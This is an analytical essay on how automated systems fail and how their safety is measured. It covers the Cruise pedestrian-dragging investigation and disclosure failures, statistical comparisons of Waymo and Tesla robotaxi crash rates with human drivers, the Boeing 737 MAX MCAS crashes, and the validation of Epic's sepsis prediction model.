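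Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. In his view, Exponent treats the car as a highly skilled robot when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, but compares it with an ordinary driver when it fails to brake in time.

### A fault tree for the dragging

The top event in this tree is that the car moves while a person is underneath it. Exponent identified two errors that led to this.

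The software wrongly classified the collision with the pedestrian as a side impact. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

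These errors belong under an "and" gate, because the car would have stayed still if the software had recognised the frontal impact or if the map had been correct. Yet Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error only a contributing factor, and Cruise wrote that the map error was not "a leading cause". The tree gives no basis for ranking one error above the other, though one might deserve more attention if it were likely to happen more often.

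A third condition under the same gate is that the software could move the car without asking a person first. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely if it had waited for remote confirmation. Requiring confirmation would also protect against other errors, including undiscovered ones.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. Koopman concludes that developers need to look for functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448, as well as for broken parts. The misjudged impact is a good example of a functional insufficiency, because the sensors worked but did not cover the area where the woman was. The map error is closer to an ordinary data mistake, though Koopman argues that such mistakes are inevitable and that the software must handle them.

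### A CAST analysis of the same crash

A CAST analysis of the dragging starts from the safety rule that a car must not move after hitting a person until someone knows where that person is. Neither of Cruise's reports uses CAST, but together with Koopman's paper they contain enough information to outline one.

| Controller | Picture of the situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The person is beside the car, and the car is not yet in the outermost lane | Pulls over without asking anyone |
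| Remote assistants in Arizona | The car has hit a pedestrian | Connect within five seconds, when the car is already moving |
| Incident team in San Francisco | This is a minor collision | Takes two hours to reclassify it as major |
| Senior managers | The press is wrongly blaming Cruise for the first collision | Concentrate on correcting the news stories and keep the fleet running |
| Regulators | Cruise's account leaves out the dragging | Cannot respond to the dragging until they learn of it |

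The remote assistants could not have prevented the dragging, because the car started moving before they had connected. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticised them for blocking traffic. If he is right, that would explain why a rule that looks dangerous in hindsight seemed sensible to the engineers.

Information was also slow to reach the people who needed it. One remote assistant later recalled seeing the woman on the car's hood and hearing bumps. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. At the scene, a contractor photographed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car's final position, and the photographs reached Cruise's database at 2:23 a.m. A full video was available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m.

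The fault tree points to repairs in the software and the map. The CAST analysis adds organisational changes, such as having remote assistants call the emergency services at once and report their observations directly to the incident team. These changes could reduce the harm from many kinds of crash, but their benefit is harder to measure than a software repair's, which engineers can test by replaying the recorded data.

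### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The company met several government agencies that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. In the meeting with NHTSA, a Cruise employee paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later.

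Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports under the SGO, which required details of what happened after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and two more senior employees had to approve it. In the second, filed on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

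California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, in part, it said, because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then paused its driving nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. Its chief executive and several other leaders left, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders meant to mislead regulators. Its investigators interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview the regulators. Some of the contractors who had been at the scene declined to be interviewed or did not reply. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Stanford CIS (2024), the university's centre for internet law, adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its analysis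 is redacted.

The omission was a safety problem, whatever Cruise intended, because its other cars could have responded to a similar collision in the same way, and a regulator who knew only about the first impact had less reason to stop them. The SGO required a first report within one day at the time and now allows five, which gives companies more time to gather the facts. Lack of time was not Cruise's main problem, though, since the report it filed eight days after the crash also left out the dragging.

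### Simulating a human driver in Santa Monica

Investigators often judge whether a system was competent by asking what a human driver would have done in its place. Waymo used a simulation to answer this question about its car's collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026.

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the basic facts. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her. She did not need an ambulance. A remote assistant called the emergency services.

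According to Waymo, its car's impact speed was under 6 mph, and an attentive human driver's would have been 14 mph. The NTSB has confirmed the car's initial speed but has not published an impact speed.

Such a simulation starts by reconstructing the positions and speeds of everyone involved from the car's recordings. The analyst then replaces the software with a modelled driver with a given response time and braking strength, and calculates the new outcome. If the driver is travelling at speed v, sees the girl at distance D, takes time t to respond and then brakes at deceleration a, the impact speed u satisfies u² = v² − 2a(D − vt). If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops before reaching her.

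Suppose the car and the human driver both brake at 7 m/s². The car must then start braking about 0.3 seconds before the human to hit the girl at 6 mph rather than the human's 14 mph. Waymo's comparison may therefore depend on a small difference in response time. If the human needs one second to respond, an impact at 14 mph means the girl appeared about 8.9 metres ahead. The table shows what would have happened if the same driver had approached at other speeds.

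| Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 20 mph | 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops before reaching her |

The result also depends on the response time. At 17 mph, a driver who needed 1.2 seconds would hit her without slowing at all.

A comparison that starts the software and a modelled human driver at 17 mph shows which brakes sooner, but not whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed beside a queue of cars outside a school. Some drivers would have gone slower, expecting children to get out, while others would have gone faster or looked away. To compare the software with people in general, the model would need to include a realistic range of speeds and levels of attention.

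NHTSA's investigation also covers whether the car obeyed speed limits, according to the document that opened it, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably exceeded the 15 mph limit moments earlier. This is possible but not certain, because the car had recently turned at a stop sign and could have accelerated gently, at less than 1 m/s², from 15 to 17 mph after it left the slower zone.

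### Incident databases

Incident databases cover many more accidents than in-depth investigations do, but in less detail. The AI Incident Database, for example, gathers reports of harm from AI systems in many fields. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents it contained in 2021 and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. They concluded that, if the 92 were representative, most AI incidents were accidents.

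There is little reason to think the published incidents were representative. A robot that injures someone in a shopping centre attracts witnesses and reporters, while a person who uses AI for fraud tries to hide it. Deliberate harm may therefore make up a much smaller share of published incidents than of all incidents.

Like the repository that Raji and colleagues used, the database cannot give a failure rate. Suppose people use system A a billion times and it fails harmfully 500 times, but only 1% of those failures reach the database. They use system B a million times and it fails harmfully 50 times, and 20% of those failures reach the database. The database then contains five incidents for A and ten for B, so B appears twice as dangerous, although it is actually 100 times as dangerous per use.

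An incident database may grow because systems are used more, the press takes more interest or reporting improves, rather than because systems are less competent. Databases are more useful for finding kinds of failure that engineers can look for in their own systems, because one well-documented case shows that a failure is possible.

The SGO is better suited to counting crashes, because companies must report every crash that meets its criteria. But the order does not require them to report how many miles their cars drove, and its criteria have changed. Since June 2025, for example, companies no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 system just because a vehicle was towed away. Reported crashes could therefore fall even if actual crashes stayed the same.

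## How do crash rates compare with those of human drivers?

When researchers count only crashes of similar severity, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Federal crash reports do not show this by themselves because they include many minor crashes that police records leave out. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, whereas drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Comparing the two sources directly therefore makes Waymo's cars appear to crash three times as often as people do. Electrek divided 1,267 reported Waymo crashes by about 125 million driverless miles and got about ten crashes per million miles, while US police records for 2022 contain about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

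### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses crashes per mile, because a fleet that doubles its driving will have about twice as many crashes even if its software stays the same. The comparison should also cover similar roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a robotaxi that drives only on city streets looks worse when compared with a human average that includes freeways.

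Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are comparable only if both sets of records use the same reporting threshold. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes to the police, while a robotaxi company risks a fine if it does not report a crash.

Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Robotaxi companies count their own crashed vehicles, so comparing their rates with the 1.9 would make robotaxis look about 74% more dangerous, relative to human drivers, than they are.

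The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. Average crash rates include drunk, distracted and speeding drivers. The average is the right benchmark for whether robotaxis crash less than the traffic around them, but careful drivers crash less than average. Suppose impaired and reckless driving makes up 2% of miles and causes 30% of crashes. All other drivers would then crash at 71% of the average rate (0.70/0.98). A robotaxi that crashes 68% less often than the average driver would crash 55% less often than this group.

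### The IIHS study

The main independent comparison comes from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint the institute paid for, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies operating Level 4 cars had filed under the Standing General Order. Many were duplicates, because companies update their reports and contractors sometimes file their own. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the event did not count as a crash, such as a parking-gate arm touching the car. They also excluded two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736 crashes.

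For each crash, the researchers read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but usually not if someone had only complained of pain and left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

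Those cars drove 49.957 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
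| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so the true rate there could easily be far above or far below the human one. The overall figure is affected by where the miles were driven, since more than half of Waymo's were in Phoenix, compared with 43% of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84, and Waymo's rate is still 67% below that.

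Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers'. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The study is too small to compare crashes with pedestrians (Waymo had one) or cyclists (Waymo had three).

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeways, which accounted for 22% of crash involvements, from the human figures. The study does not show how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways, where they later entered construction zones. The remaining roads do not match exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and the researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for this. Their San Francisco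 figures for human drivers also include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city.

### How certain is the difference?

The number of crashes in a given distance varies by chance. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!, where μ is the average. A 95% interval for Waymo's true average runs from about 49 to 82 crashes, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. At the lower end, 64 or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, and at the upper end, 64 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

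The judgement about which crashes to count has a much larger effect.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All, including minor contacts | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is unfair to Waymo because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged not reportable. That is unlikely, because across all companies, the federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed and 68% of those they judged reportable.

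The study still depends on Waymo for both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable because people had to read every report. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, by place and by whether a human was supervising. They also want the agency to mark the best record of each crash, stop companies from redacting whole descriptions and use the same injury scale as the police. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

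### Waymo's own figures and insurance claims

In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

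Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The second figure implies three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count this small could be low by chance, but the upper end of its Poisson interval is only about nine, so the reduction is probably at least 85% if the human benchmark is right.

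Waymo makes two adjustments that can raise the human benchmark. It divides the number of injury crashes in police records by 0.68, to allow for the 32% that drivers do not report. Without this correction, the comparison would show Waymo's cars having about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

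Both adjustments are reasonable, but they can change the benchmark greatly. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the benchmark by a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on busy city streets instead of drivers throughout the surrounding region.

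Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers. Because other people make these claims against the car's owner, the figures leave out many crashes in which somebody else was at fault.

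Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes an objection that comparing robotaxis with average cars, many of them old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo had only two injury claims, though, so the true reduction in such claims compared with all drivers could be as small as about 71%. The study is also not independent, because Waymo published it and three of its six authors also worked on the company's 56.7-million-mile study.

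### Which kinds of crash happen?

Most other companies publish too little mileage data for a comparison of crash rates. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. This comparison cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often could have the same mix.

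Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify companies' accounts of crashes, and compared 828 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes by human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle struck it.

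The finding about turns is less certain, because the federal reports lack the detail needed to check the model's classifications directly. The model's classifications also tended to follow the company's account of events. According to the recorded areas of contact, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. People who read the same accounts, as the IIHS researchers did, may be swayed in the same way.

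Jang also identifies three ways the federal data can mislead an analyst. One is that companies record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's, and may mistake one company's record for the whole industry's.

Towing is a poor sign of a serious crash when one of the vehicles is automated, because companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. If towing either vehicle counts as evidence of a serious crash, backing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. If only towing the other vehicle counts, no backing crashes remain.

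Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the severity comparison, somebody was injured in 28% of the automated cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When the automated cars had passengers, somebody was injured in 44% of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that its 82% reduction in airbag deployments does not depend on whether anyone is inside.

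### Why deaths need far more data

US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even a large fleet may drive for years without providing much evidence about its death rate. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore 3/n. The same rule of three determines how long a company needs to verify a repair to a rare fault.

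Showing that a fleet's death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles thus requires 3/0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety.

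Even a much safer fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles on average, and only a 22% chance of having none. After one death, it would need about 395 million miles in total to show a rate below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and after two deaths, about 525 million.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a Level 4 car in the federal reports up to December 2024. For Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the national rate. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways. At that rate, a fleet would have a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

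Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be enough to pass the test if its cars had been in no fatal crashes. The company does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It reports three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report it has not yet obtained adds another.

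| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Only a count of zero would put the upper limit below the national rate of 1.2. A count of zero or one would put it below the higher figure of 2.2 for city streets. The evidence is growing quickly, since Waymo drove about 100 million of these miles in the first half of 2026.

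These calculations assume a constant rate, but Waymo's miles come from many software versions and a growing number of cities. A faulty release could be much more dangerous for several weeks without changing the long-run average much.

### Tesla and the other operators

A crash rate can mislead when the crashes and the miles do not match, as with Tesla's robotaxis. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. That autumn, Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed once every 62,500 miles, compared with once every 98,600 miles for Waymo. But Tesla's rate was based on four crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 24,000 miles to one every 229,000.

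By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek estimated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers (Fortune, 2026). However, the crashes included backing into objects at 1 or 2 mph, which few drivers would report, and safety monitors may have prevented other crashes. The estimate therefore does not show whether Tesla's software drives better or worse than a person.

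Tesla's robotaxis began driving without a supervisor in the car in January 2026. In July, the company claimed 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The claim is hard to check because "notable" is not a category in the federal reporting order.

According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla later reported that its driverless cars had driven 3.1 million miles by 18 October with no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

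If those estimates are right and Tesla counted both groups the same way, drivers who crashed at the human rate would have about a one in 9,000 chance (e^(−9.1)) of causing no injury crashes. They would have a 59% chance of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists, so hitting none is almost no evidence of a lower rate.

But Tesla's injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Tesla's human estimate works out at about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for Austin, which counts injury crashes regardless of who hit whom. If Tesla's benchmark does the same, Tesla has excluded some crashes from its own count but not from the human one. If only half of the human injury crashes met Tesla's condition, the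 expected number would fall to about 4.6 and the chance of having none would rise to 1%. The result would still favour Tesla, but less strongly.

It would also apply only to the places and speeds at which Tesla drives. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in the federal file for automated driving systems, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and no crashes on a highway. Dividing these 43 reports by 3.1 million miles would also give a misleading rate, because the reports include crashes with safety monitors on board, but the mileage excludes supervised driving.

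Tesla also tests Cybercabs that have steering wheels and human drivers, and excludes their miles from its 3.1 million. These cars had four reported crashes in September 2026 with driver assistance active, two of which caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge what part the software played.

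For most other operators, even mileage data is missing. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people would or might have reported to the police. Cruise's crash rate would be about half the human average of 4.06 per million miles if it had driven 20 million miles, but about twice that average if it had driven 5 million. The California DMV collects some mileage data, and companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025. But that total covers only testing in one state, so analysts cannot simply combine it with national crash reports.

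### How a low average can hide a repeated failure

A fleet can crash much less often than human drivers overall and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone, and a robotaxi crashes ten times as often as a human driver there but 80% less often everywhere else. If the human rate is the same on all roads, the robotaxi's overall rate is 0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 10, or about 0.201 times the human rate, which is still about 80% lower.

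Many failures, such as passing a stopped school bus, usually do not affect the crash rate, because the car hits nothing. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman argues that dashboards of overall safety can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases.

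Every car with the same faulty software may make the same mistake until the company corrects it, whereas one person's failure to understand the rules for school buses does not spread to other drivers. A regulator can therefore have good reason to restrict a fleet in one situation even if its average crash rate is low. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence on California's concern about freeways.

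An analyst judging a particular failure needs to know how often the situation arises as well as how often the car mishandles it. If Waymo's cars illegally passed a school bus once in every 5,000 encounters, they would be safer than human drivers who did so once in 1,000, but more dangerous than human drivers who did so once in 10,000.

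## What harm has incompetent automation done outside driving?

A robotaxi crash usually has witnesses, and the company must report it to a federal regulator. Other automated systems have failed at their tasks for years before anyone measured the harm. Four of the best-documented cases come from aviation, medicine, welfare administration and policing.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the engine housings made the aircraft less stable just before a stall, the state in which the wings stop producing additional lift. Pilots could pull the nose up through the last few degrees before a stall more easily than US certification rules allowed. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose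 down.

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the reading was too high, MCAS lowered the nose, and could do so again if the reading stayed high. This was the right response when the angle was actually too high, but MCAS could not distinguish a high angle from a broken sensor.

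On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both crashes, a sensor failed and MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

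Boeing had counted on pilots to correct a false activation. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. But a congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic", CBS News reported. Boeing noted the result in six internal reports but did not tell its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not require it to. One employee questioned the use of a single sensor, and an engineer asked about repeated activations. Boeing also removed references to MCAS from pilots' manuals, so airline crews were less likely than the test pilot to recognise the problem.

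After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. The staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were inadequate.

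The FAA (2020) treated MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the tail as separate safety issues. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, the corrected MCAS compares both sensors before it acts, activates only once, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required a cockpit alert for when the sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

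Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, because MCAS can stay off when the sensors disagree, and a pilot who knows about the aircraft's handling can fly it without the software. If each sensor gave a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and one fault in 100 affected both sensors (for instance, because of a shared maintenance error), requiring both to agree would cut false activations to about one flight in 10 million.

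### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model to warn hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. The model was a formula that combined weighted items from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. When the score passed a threshold, the software sent an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

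*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
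| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Even the correct alerts often added little, because doctors were already treating most of those patients promptly. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

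Karandeep Singh, who led the study, attributed the gap between his team's results and Epic's to how Epic had defined sepsis during development. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset from the doctor's first intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis and is not rewarded for finding the cases they miss. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. Singh considered Epic's definition clinically unhelpful, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

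A later study tested the model using only data from before patients received any tests or treatment for sepsis. On that data, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

### Why most alerts are false

As with unfamiliar objects on the road, most alerts for a rare condition can be false even when the detector is good. If a share b of patients have the condition (the base rate), and the detector flags a share s of them and a share f of everyone else, an alert is correct with probability sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

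In the Michigan study, b was about 7%, s was 33% and f was 17%. The first row of the table applies these figures to 10,000 patients, and the other rows show what would happen with a lower base rate or a better detector.

| Cases caught | Healthy patients flagged | Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17% | 7% | 231 | 1,581 | 87% |
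| 33% | 17% | 3% | 99 | 1,649 | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 7% | 630 | 930 | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 270 | 970 | 78% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 270 | 97 | 26% |

("Healthy" here means only that the patient does not have sepsis.)

A detector can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 1%, as in the braking example, and patients flagged in Michigan had a risk of 12%. However, staff may start to ignore alerts if they find that seven in eight are false. The 1,709 missed cases are harder to excuse because staff received no alert for them.

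### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the original's share.

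The new model also gave some useful warning in the cases it caught, with the median alert coming 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted, depending on the health system. But the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if the patient eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so the study does not show how the model performs on cases that doctors never recognise.

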